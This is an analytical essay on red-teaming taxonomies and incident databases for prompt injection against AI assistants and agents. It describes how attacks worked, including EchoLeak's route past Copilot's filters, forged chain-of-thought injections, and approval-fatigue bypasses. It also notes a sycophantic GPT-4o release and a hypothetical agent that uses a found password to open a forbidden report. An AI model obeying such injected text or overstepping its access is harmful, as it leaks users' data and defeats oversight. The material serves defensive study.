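MITRE's two labels, "exercise" and "incident", seem to depend on who carried out the attack, not on whether it reached real users. Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly put a poisoned add-on for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in a public registry. Sixteen people downloaded and ran it within eight hours. MITRE labels the case an exercise because O'Reilly used his access only to warn them. It labels the Skynet malware an incident, although the malware was unfinished and its prompt didn't work.

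Organizations don't use the word "incident" consistently. MITRE (2026) described its OpenClaw investigation as an analysis of "critical incidents", but it labels all four resulting case studies as exercises. In one, a web page made the assistant run a script that added the attacker's instructions to its future system prompts. OWASP's (2025) incident round-ups also combine documented exploits with research findings.

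The public AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, records events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors group reports of the same event under one number. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), also public, catalogues weaknesses in models, data and systems, whether or not they have harmed anyone.

| | ATLAS | AI Incident Database | AVID |
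|---|---|---|---|
| Basic entry | A technique, illustrated by case studies | A harmful or nearly harmful event | A weakness |
| Requires an attacker | Yes | No | No |
| Requires harm or near harm | No | Yes | No |
| Most useful to a red team for | Planning the steps of an attack | Finding harms nobody thought to test | Checking for known flaws |

One entry in AVID (2023) describes researchers who adjusted malicious network traffic until a Palo Alto Networks detector no longer recognized it. AVID classifies the flaw under security, as an adversarial example, and labels the stages of development it affects. The entry is adapted from an ATLAS case study, so a red team that finds the attack in both places doesn't have two independent pieces of evidence.

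The databases can also classify the same events differently. Chatbots sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker could publish malware under one of the invented names. The AI Incident Database lists this as incident 731 because developers downloaded such packages thousands of times. MITRE cites that record but labels its own case study an exercise by the two security companies that investigated the problem. Each label suits its database, but a combined count of "incidents" from both would be meaningless.

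### Thirteen disclosed injections

Damianakis and Psounis separated wording from delivery in thirteen prompt injections against real products, disclosed between 2024 and 2026. All thirteen used instruction manipulation, one of the six PIAtlas classes. Five used structural spoofing, or six counting a documented variant. Social engineering, scenario framing and output coercion each appeared in two, and obfuscation appeared in one, or two counting a variant. Three attacks combined three classes, and none used more.

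The wording was often plain, and much of the ingenuity went into the delivery, as these five cases show.

| Target | What the text did | How it arrived or stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Comet browser | Gave a plain instruction | Behind a spoiler tag on Reddit |
| GitHub Copilot ("YOLO mode") | Gave a plain instruction | In a comment in source code |
| GitHub Copilot Chat ("CamoLeak") | Asked for an answer made up of one image per letter | In an invisible comment; data left through the image addresses |
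| ChatGPT Atlas ("Omnibox") | Gave a direct instruction disguised as a web address | Through the browser's address bar |
| ChatGPT Atlas (page text) | Addressed ChatGPT by name | In plain view on a web page |

A red team could try every PIAtlas technique in the body of an email and never test a spoiler tag or an address bar. The wording in the incident records was also simpler than in LLMail-Inject, where contestants usually disguised their requests and combined more classes. Those contestants had to get past a known defense and could keep trying for points, while someone demonstrating a flaw in a product can stop as soon as one version works. The plain wording may therefore only mean that nothing more elaborate was needed.

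These thirteen cases are weak evidence about criminals. Each is credited to researchers or companies, including Brave, whose browser competes with Comet. At least four are also in ATLAS, and MITRE labels those four as exercises. Damianakis and Psounis warn that the set is small and biased toward systems connected to tools, and that it is no reason to leave the rarer classes out of benchmarks.

### EchoLeak

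In June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs described EchoLeak, a planted-email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's work files and messages. The email could make Copilot send private data to an outsider, even if the victim never opened the email or clicked anything.

The attacker sends the email. When the user later asks Copilot a question, the assistant retrieves the email along with other material that seems relevant. The email's instructions make Copilot search data the user can access and put sensitive information into the address of an image in its reply. The user's software then requests the image automatically, which sends the data out.

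| Obstacle | How the attack got past it | Covered by PIAtlas |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that detects injections | Text written as if to a human reader, with no mention of AI | Yes, as instruction manipulation |
| The user's chance to notice the source | A request, "for compliance", not to mention the email | Yes, as social engineering |
| A filter that removes outside links | A link format the filter missed | No |
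| Limits on where images can come from | A request through an approved address | No |

The attack had to get past several layers of protection in Copilot. PIAtlas records only the two wording tricks. The grid of Iyer and colleagues allows one defense layer per attack, so it would record only one of the four obstacles. A red team that copied the email's wording into a benchmark would therefore test only part of the attack, and a system whose model resisted it might still have a flawed link filter.

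In a 2025 analysis, Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. Researchers carried out the attack on a real product. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and there is no evidence that anyone used it against customers. MITRE labels it an exercise and added it to ATLAS in June 2026, a year after the disclosure.

### Microsoft's list before and after a year of attacks

Microsoft's taxonomy of failures in AI agents offers a rare chance to compare a defender's predictions with later experience. According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the April 2025 version was based on interviews with practitioners, threat modeling with other companies and some early operational experience. The June 2026 revision followed twelve months of red teaming against deployed agents and added seven categories.

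| New category | What happens |
|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A third-party plugin or tool description contains instructions that change the agent's behavior |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task quietly redirect the agent's goal |
| Trust escalation between agents | A compromised agent gives a false identity or inflated permissions, and the coordinating agent doesn't check |
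| Visual attack | Tiny text, off-screen buttons or images direct an agent that operates a graphical interface |
| Session contamination | Material introduced early on biases later steps, though no single step looks wrong |
| Plugin protocol abuse | An attacker exploits the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, the structure of its prompt or its rules for asking permission |

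The red team's results supported some of the original predictions. The red team most consistently exploited human approval bypass, which was already on the 2025 list. Testers wore people down with repeated requests for consent, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. In several tests, an outside input led to serious harm without any human action after the user started the agent. Prompt injection through outside content, also on the original list, was the most reliable way in. Testers often combined it with memory poisoning, in which one successful injection plants instructions that the agent retrieves in later sessions.

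The revision also changed how seriously Microsoft takes some failures. When a chatbot reveals its system prompt, the damage is mostly to its owner's reputation. With agents, many of the most damaging attacks depended on first learning what tools or safeguards the system had, which testers could often do just by asking.

New technology explains several of the additions at least as well as red teaming does. The 2025 list had no dedicated category for agents that operate graphical interfaces, and its category for compromised functions predated the spread of MCP. Security researchers published 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025. OpenClaw launched in January 2026, and its marketplace soon contained 336 malicious plugins. Goal hijacking, by contrast, was split off from the existing category for compromised agents, which hadn't separated the method of attack from the aim of redirecting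 the agent.

Microsoft also writes that the year's findings "falsified" some predictions, but it doesn't say which, and it describes frequencies in words such as "very high" without giving counts. Other defenders can use the revision to add tests, but not to decide which tests to drop. The red team presumably knew the 2025 list and tested for what was on it, which would make listed failures look more common than unlisted ones. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that a careful defender's list can be largely right about the main dangers and still need seven more categories fourteen months later.

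### Failures with no attacker

Some serious failures fall outside attack taxonomies because they involve no attacker. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

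OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy and released the update. A longer list of jailbreaks and injections would not have helped, because the model flattered users who were asking ordinary questions.

An AI agent could also break a rule during an ordinary task without any stranger's help. For example, an employee might ask the email assistant for a report that the assistant isn't allowed to open, and the assistant might get it by using a colleague's password it found in an old message.

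A taxonomy based on attackers' methods has no category for this failure, since no outsider supplied a method. A list organized by defense covers it better because it identifies the restriction that failed, whether the cause was a stranger's email or the model's own way of finishing a task. A red team could then test that restriction in both situations. The sycophancy case is harder to fit into either kind of list, because no barrier failed. The AI Incident Database could include both kinds of failure, since it requires only harm or near harm.

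### What never reaches the record

Half of the 13 real incidents in ATLAS took about seven months or more to appear there, and two took nearly three years or longer. Some of that delay was outside MITRE's control. Oligo found that attackers had been exploiting Ray, the software in the ShadowRay case, for at least seven months, and the intruder behind SesameOp had been inside the victim's system for several months when Microsoft investigated. MITRE published the four OpenClaw cases much faster, within two weeks of the events, but those were exercises, in which the attackers had good reason to explain immediately what they had done.

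An attack that nobody detects provides no date for measuring a delay, so the real average delay is unknowable and probably longer. ATT&CK is also biased toward attacks that defenders can see, but the bias may be stronger for AI, where a successful attack can consist of an assistant sending an ordinary email.

Companies also decide which failures to treat as security flaws. Lumia Security showed that someone with access to a victim's computer could steal login tokens from the desktop versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational, and Microsoft decided the attack didn't qualify for a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw. The makers of Ray still dispute that its lack of a login check is a flaw, since they designed it for use inside safe networks. The flaw has a CVE number, but its entry is marked as disputed, so some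 security scans don't flag it. These decisions may be reasonable, but a taxonomy built only from undisputed CVE entries would leave out the token theft, which works, and the attack on Ray, which criminals have used.

Defenders wrote nearly all of the reports behind the 13 incidents. Seven came from security companies, four from the company whose service the attackers had abused, one from Microsoft's incident response team and one from a government. Security companies usually have the best evidence, but they also benefit from the publicity. Trend Micro called its contribution "rare and highly impactful" when MITRE accepted its case study, which MITRE labels an exercise. In the distillation case, Anthropic was both the target and the reporter. The ATLAS entry cites only Anthropic's post, repeats its argument about export controls and includes no response from the three Chinese laboratories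 that Anthropic accused.

Sharing incidents confidentially could bring in cases that companies don't want to publicize. CTID (2024), MITRE's research center for work with industry, set up a system for capturing and sharing AI incidents with 15 organizations, including JPMorgan Chase, Intel and Microsoft. Most organizations of that size have security staff who might notice if an AI assistant emailed meeting notes to a stranger. Small companies probably lack such staff, so they may not notice or report these incidents.

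## How to look for attacks a taxonomy lacks

Competitions and incident reports reveal a missing category only if someone happens to use an attack from that category and someone else keeps the evidence. A red team can also look for gaps deliberately. The easiest place to start is its own labeled results, because an attack that fits no category in the taxonomy usually gets a label anyway.

### Signs of a poor fit

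Catch-all categories are the most visible sign that a taxonomy lacks some attacks. Iyer and colleagues found 60 of them in their taxonomy, and these six contained the most new attacks, meaning attacks that a paper presented as its own invention.

| Catch-all category | Attacks in it | New attacks | Share new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | 126 | 40 | 32% |
| GCG and its variants | 67 | 27 | 40% |
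| Repeated rewriting by a language model | 57 | 40 | 70% |
| Attackers trained by reinforcement learning | 56 | 35 | 63% |
| Steering a model's internal signals | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| Evolutionary search | 25 | 17 | 68% |

A category's size alone is a weak sign that the taxonomy lacks attacks there. The category for altered images is the largest, but most of its attacks were already known. The category for repeated rewriting is less than half as big, but 70% of its attacks are new, which suggests that researchers are inventing them faster than the taxonomy's maintainers are separating them.

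Four of the six categories (all but altered images and steering) describe how an attacker searches for a text, not what the text does. Iyer and colleagues suggest splitting repeated rewriting into narrower search methods, but the categories still wouldn't show whether a text forged a system message or invented an emergency. Adding a second set of labels for what the texts do would be a better fix. The taxonomy also has only one entry for hybrid jailbreaks and one for composite injections, although attackers routinely combine techniques.

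Disagreement between labelers is another sign that a category may be missing. Two experts separately labeled 115 attacks and chose the same entry, out of 507, for 70.4% of them. Many of their disputes were about how specific to be, but in 16 cases they put the attack in different cells of the grid. Ten of those 16 came from the 30 attacks involving information disclosure or service disruption, and only six from the other 85. Papers also claimed novelty more often in those two areas (40% and 34% of mentions) than for jailbreaks (22%). These numbers are small, and vague definitions can cause disputes even when no category is missing. Still, a team with a day to look for missing categories should probably start with those two areas. The most useful cases are those that labelers still dispute after discussing them, which happened with 12 of the 115 attacks here.

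The rate of new entries seems like the most direct measure of completeness, but it depends heavily on what counts as new. According to Iyer and colleagues, the share of attack mentions that were new fell from 26.9% in late 2023 to 14.7% in late 2024, then rose to 20.4% in the first half of 2026. They conclude that about a fifth of newly reported attacks extend the taxonomy. That goes too far, because the figure counts attacks that researchers call their own, and many of those were placed in existing entries. The taxonomy had 505 entries when the model classified the attacks, and the team added only two afterward. Those two additions suggest that the list was almost complete, even though researchers were still claiming new attacks at a high rate. How reliable that suggestion is depends on how narrow the entries are, and 60 of them are catch-alls.

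Attacks that the classifying model couldn't place deserve the closest reading. The model had the option to match an attack to no entry, and 161 attacks ended up without one. Papers had presented 41 of these as new. When the team read the 41, most were broad terms such as "semantic manipulation", methods outside the taxonomy's scope, or not attacks at all. About eight were borderline, and several of those already had an entry under another name. The team concluded that none needed a new category. That may well be right, but the team also wrote the taxonomy, and someone with no stake in it would be a better judge.

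### Why nothing needed a seventh class

Damianakis and Psounis report that none of the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier schemes required a seventh class in PIAtlas. This could mean that the six classes are complete, or that their definitions are loose enough to fit any category.

Only 779 of the categories in the test could have shown that a class was missing, because the researchers set aside the other 709 for describing delivery, goals or other properties that PIAtlas excludes. PIAtlas also has a default class, instruction manipulation, which fits almost any injection. If someone discovered that an innocent-looking phrase makes models obey, for reasons nobody understands, a labeler would find an instruction in the text, apply the default class and not report a missing one.

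The definitions aren't broad enough to fit every conceivable attack, though. Each class depends on a particular part of the injected text, and Damianakis and Psounis say that an attack working through a part none of the six covers would prove them wrong. They rightly call the coverage of the six classes a hypothesis. The fit with earlier schemes is weak support for it, because the researchers consulted the published attacks when they designed the classes, and the earlier schemes describe many of the same attacks.

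Another test depends less on the definitions. One program, instructed to represent how each text was built, converted 4,663 attack templates into vectors, and a second program grouped the vectors without seeing any labels. The groups agreed with the PIAtlas labels at 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping the templates by benchmark scored 0.40.

In a version with ten groups, one group of 503 templates had no dominant technique. A red team could search such a group for unnamed attacks, but it should expect many false leads because the grouping still depended heavily on each benchmark's typical wording. Templates from different benchmarks that used identical techniques landed in the same group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs.

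### Estimating what nobody has found

Statisticians have ways to estimate how much a search has missed. Suppose a red team has collected 400 successful attacks on the email assistant and sorted them into kinds, and 30 of those kinds appear exactly once. By the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next success will be of an unseen kind is 30/400, or 7.5%. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea.

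This works because the next success is much like one picked at random from the 400. The chance that a randomly picked success has no match among the other 399 is exactly 30 in 400, because only the 30 one-off attacks have no match. The next success therefore has about the same chance of being a new kind.

The estimate is a probability and doesn't show how many kinds of attack are missing. A 7.5% chance could come from one fairly common kind that the team has been unlucky to miss or from a hundred rare ones. The estimate also depends on careful sorting. If a labeler puts all 30 one-offs into a catch-all category, no kind appears exactly once and the estimate drops to zero. The same happens if attackers resubmit every winning text, because each kind then appears at least twice. The team would seem to have found everything, so it needs to remove near-duplicates before counting.

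Capture-recapture estimates the number of kinds. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one red team finds 40 kinds of attack, another finds 30, and 20 kinds are on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's kinds. If the second team's finds are a fair sample of everything that works, the first team also found two-thirds of the total, so

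total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60.

Together the teams found 50 kinds, so they probably missed about ten.

The calculation assumes that the teams search independently, but two teams working from the same list don't. Suppose 60 kinds of attack work, but the list contains only 48 of them and neither team looks beyond it. The teams again find 40 and 30 kinds, but they will have about 25 in common because they are searching a smaller space.

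| | Independent searches | Searches from one list |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds each team finds | 40 and 30 | 40 and 30 |
| Kinds both teams find | 20 | 25 |
| Kinds found in all | 50 | 45 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 48 |
| Estimated number missed | 10 | 3 |
| Actual number missed | 10 | 15 |

The second estimate equals the number of working attacks on the list, so the teams appear nearly done even though they missed more than before. Easy attacks also make the estimate too low, because both teams find them and the overlap grows. If the teams divide up the work so that one tests emails and the other tests web pages, they will share few finds and the estimate will be too high.

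Marcel Böhme brought these methods to software testing in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018). He applied them to fuzzers, which are programs that test software by running it on many generated inputs. Each input is treated like an animal caught by a biologist, and its species might be the path it takes through the tested software's code. A tester can then estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new and decide whether to continue.

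Many fuzzers build on their own discoveries, so each find makes others more likely. Böhme and two colleagues found in 2021 that the standard estimates are much too low for these fuzzers. An adaptive attacker on an AI system also builds on its successes, so a red team should treat a low Good-Turing figure from its search as a minimum.

### Searching from a list

Automated attackers can run far more tests than people can, but they don't necessarily try more kinds of attack. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, earlier automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method for finding jailbreaks, addressed the repetition by making a grid of risk categories and attack styles and searching for an attack to fill every cell. This forces variety, but only within the categories and styles chosen for the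 grid.

*AutoPI*, released in November 2026, does something similar for prompt injection, with PIAtlas as its list. It first tries a standard attack template. If that fails, a language model writes one short line for each of 132 sub-techniques, the finest level of the taxonomy. After each failed attempt, the same model reads the record, diagnoses why the attempt failed (for example, the agent treated the line as data), and rewrites the line, up to three times per sub-technique. The maximum is therefore 529 attempts (1 + 132 × 4).

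In one scenario, a user asks an agent to summarize an article and send the summary to Alice, and the attacker wants the agent to send her a phishing link. The seventh attempt, a fake error message on the article's web page, worked. It told the agent that the summary was blocked and to send the link instead.

*AutoPI* can instead spend the same number of attempts rewriting the standard template. This broke more of AgentDojo's scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B but used fewer techniques. The table compares both strategies with PIMiner, which collects attack strategies in advance, and Climbing the Hill, which trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning. Each attacker's success rate was measured with no more computing power than the sweep used. The technique counts for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill come from longer runs, which should raise them. To correct for differences in the number of successes,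 the last column counts the techniques in random samples of 98 successes.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Techniques per 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoPI*, sweeping the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |
| *AutoPI*, rewriting the template | 67.0% | 20 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |

Climbing the Hill is easily the best at breaking scenarios, but more than 99% of its successful texts include a claim to some kind of authority. A model trained only on those texts might remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack. The sweep found working attacks that the other methods missed, including one written entirely in French and one that asked for a script in which the assistant carries out the attacker's request.

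Because *AutoPI* measures variety with the same taxonomy it writes from, it includes three checks for circularity.

- **Blind labels.** Claude Opus 5.5 labeled every successful text three times without knowing which attacker had written it, and a technique counted if at least two of the three labelings included it. Only 78% of the sweep's successful lines carried the technique they were supposed to use, so the labels don't simply repeat the instructions.
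- **Equal numbers of successes.** With 98 successes each, the sweep still leads, but its margin over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5. With only eight successes each on the IPI Arena benchmark, PIMiner shows 16.9 techniques and the sweep 8.8, because PIMiner packs about five techniques into each text.
- **A measure without a taxonomy.** Two programs scored how different the texts were from one another. One rated the sweep and PIMiner about equal, and the other put PIMiner ahead. The sweep led on both only when the comparison left out scenarios that the standard template could already break.

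The checks support the claim that the sweep makes more PIAtlas techniques work, but give weaker support to the claim that its attacks are more varied in general. The labeling slightly favored *AutoPI*, because a safety filter blocked some of the labeling, which removed about 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios from the count.

None of the checks can establish how many techniques PIAtlas lacks. The labelers could choose only from its 34 techniques, so the results would look much the same if dozens of others were missing. The sweep made 31 techniques work and three rival attackers together made 28 work, with 25 in common, so all 34 worked for at least one attacker. The capture-recapture formula gives a total of about 35, but this would suggest an almost complete search only if the labelers could have recorded techniques outside PIAtlas. *AutoPI* can run from a different taxonomy, though nobody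 has reported trying it. Scoring the same attacks with two taxonomies would at least show how much of the lead depends on the choice of list.

### Searching beyond a list

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws up its own list for each agent. The system first reads the agent's description and tools to work out where outside text could enter and what damage the agent could do. It then proposes tests, each combining a consequence, a method and an environment. One test might try to make the agent email a stranger by hiding the instruction among the action items in a calendar event. A combination counts as a unique vulnerability if at least one test of it succeeds.

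ASPIRE has two parts that suggest tests. One explores untried consequences and environments, and the other follows up on promising leads. He, Mitra and colleagues ran each part alone and then both together.

| Suggests tests | Share of tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting part only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Exploring part only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both parts | 52.4% | 96 |

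When the exploiting part worked alone, it was limited to candidates from the initial study of the agent, much like a defender who lists likely attacks from the system's design and then tests them thoroughly. It succeeded more often than the exploring part but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. A team that looked only at success rates would have chosen the part that was worse at finding gaps.

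The 96 unique vulnerabilities may involve only a handful of methods, since one trick that works in ten environments can count ten times. The combined version may also have run more tests, because each part can suggest up to eight per round. Even so, some of the vulnerabilities would be hard to find from a list of wordings. In one, the entire injection was in the title of an empty Slack channel, and it led the agent to invite outsiders to the workspace.

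GPT-Red, the attacking model that OpenAI announced in July 2026, learns by playing against other models. It earns a reward for a successful attack, and the defenders earn one for resisting and finishing their task. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, OpenAI found that the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Adding many defenders, each robust to different attacks, pushed it to look for each defender's weaknesses. In an early run against nine defenders, the attacks that worked on one often failed on others. Variety among the defenders thus helped broaden the range of attacks, as a taxonomy does for *AutoPI*, without anyone having to name the categories.

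An early version of GPT-Red found what OpenAI calls a novel class of attack, the fake chain of thought. The attacker plants text that imitates the target's private reasoning, and the target continues from it as though the decision were already made. In OpenAI's example, a search result contained forged reasoning about a made-up rule that required uploading a folder to an outside address, and GPT-5.1 sent the data. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on the later GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained with GPT-Red's help.

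Whether this was a new class depends on the taxonomy. In PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis put forged reasoning under structural spoofing, together with fake system messages, so the discovery adds no class. A red team that had tested only fake system messages could have marked structural spoofing as covered and missed an attack that nearly always worked. This is a good reason to doubt that coverage is complete when it is measured by broad classes. Another group discovered the same attack at about the same time, so a determined human could probably have found it.

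GPT-Red can find only the attacks that its rules allow. In training for indirect injection, it could alter one tool response or a few unprivileged files, so it could not discover an attack that needs two cooperating web pages. OpenAI judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks by reading them, without a published measure, and acknowledges that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of Gray Swan's competition, compared with 13% for human red teamers. That success rate is impressive, but a model could achieve it with a narrow range of attacks.

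### What each remedy costs

A red team that suspects its list is incomplete has several options, and most of them are affordable.

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use several taxonomies at once | Relabeling existing tests, then filling the gaps | The lists may share sources and omissions |
| Have outsiders write the list | Their time, and access to the system | They may not know about internal defenses |
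| Use testers who haven't seen the list | Skilled labor, some of it spent rediscovering known attacks | They still know the famous attacks |
| Reserve a share of unscripted testing | Fewer tests of listed attacks | Results are hard to repeat or compare |
| Publish results for each class | Little, if the labels exist | It reveals gaps only within the list |

Using several taxonomies is the obvious first step, because the team can start by sorting tests it has already run. The second taxonomy should sort attacks by a different property from the first. Two taxonomies based on wording will probably group the tests similarly, but one based on delivery channel can show that every test so far arrived by email.

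The number of combinations to test grows quickly. With 34 techniques, five channels and three goals, there are 510. Software testers often cover every pair instead, so that each technique is tested at least once in each channel and with each goal, and each channel is tested with each goal. Here that takes only 170 tests. This approach can miss an attack that needs one particular combination of all three, and one test per pair is too few for a model that doesn't always respond the same way. It is still far better than testing the 34 techniques in only one channel.

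Outside red teamers help only if the developer lets them choose their own categories. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, treat the makeup of the team, its access and the guidance it gets as separate design decisions. A developer can most easily undo the benefit through its guidance. Outsiders who receive the developer's list of categories on the first day will probably report their findings under those headings. A simple precaution is to have them write down their own categories before they see the official ones.

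Testers who haven't seen the list also make capture-recapture more trustworthy, because their search is closer to independent, though not fully so, since anyone good at this work has read about the same well-known attacks. Hiring testers from different backgrounds should help more than hiding the list, because someone who used to investigate email fraud will try things that a machine-learning researcher won't.

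Unscripted testing is the most direct way to find attacks a taxonomy lacks, because the taxonomy doesn't limit what testers try. It also lets a team estimate how much is missing. If a red team gets 50 independent successes from unscripted work and four fit no category, the taxonomy lacks about 8% of what those testers can do. If all 50 fit, the team can be 95% confident that the missing share is below about 6%. Both figures apply only to attackers like those testers, and both require a labeler who is free to answer "none of these". Unscripted work produces no tidy chart and may find nothing for a week, so a manager with a release date will be tempted to cut it. A team should therefore fix its share of the budget in advance, even if that share is only a tenth.

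*AutoPI* recommends publishing results for each class, for both benchmarks and defenses, and doing so takes little work. Readers can then see which classes a claim of robustness is based on. The published table should include a row for attacks that fit no class, or it will give the impression that there were none.

Releasing the attack texts is even more useful, because other people can sort them again, as Damianakis and Psounis did with the entries from LLMail-Inject. Some of the texts may still work on some systems, so a company may reasonably wait for a fix before releasing them.
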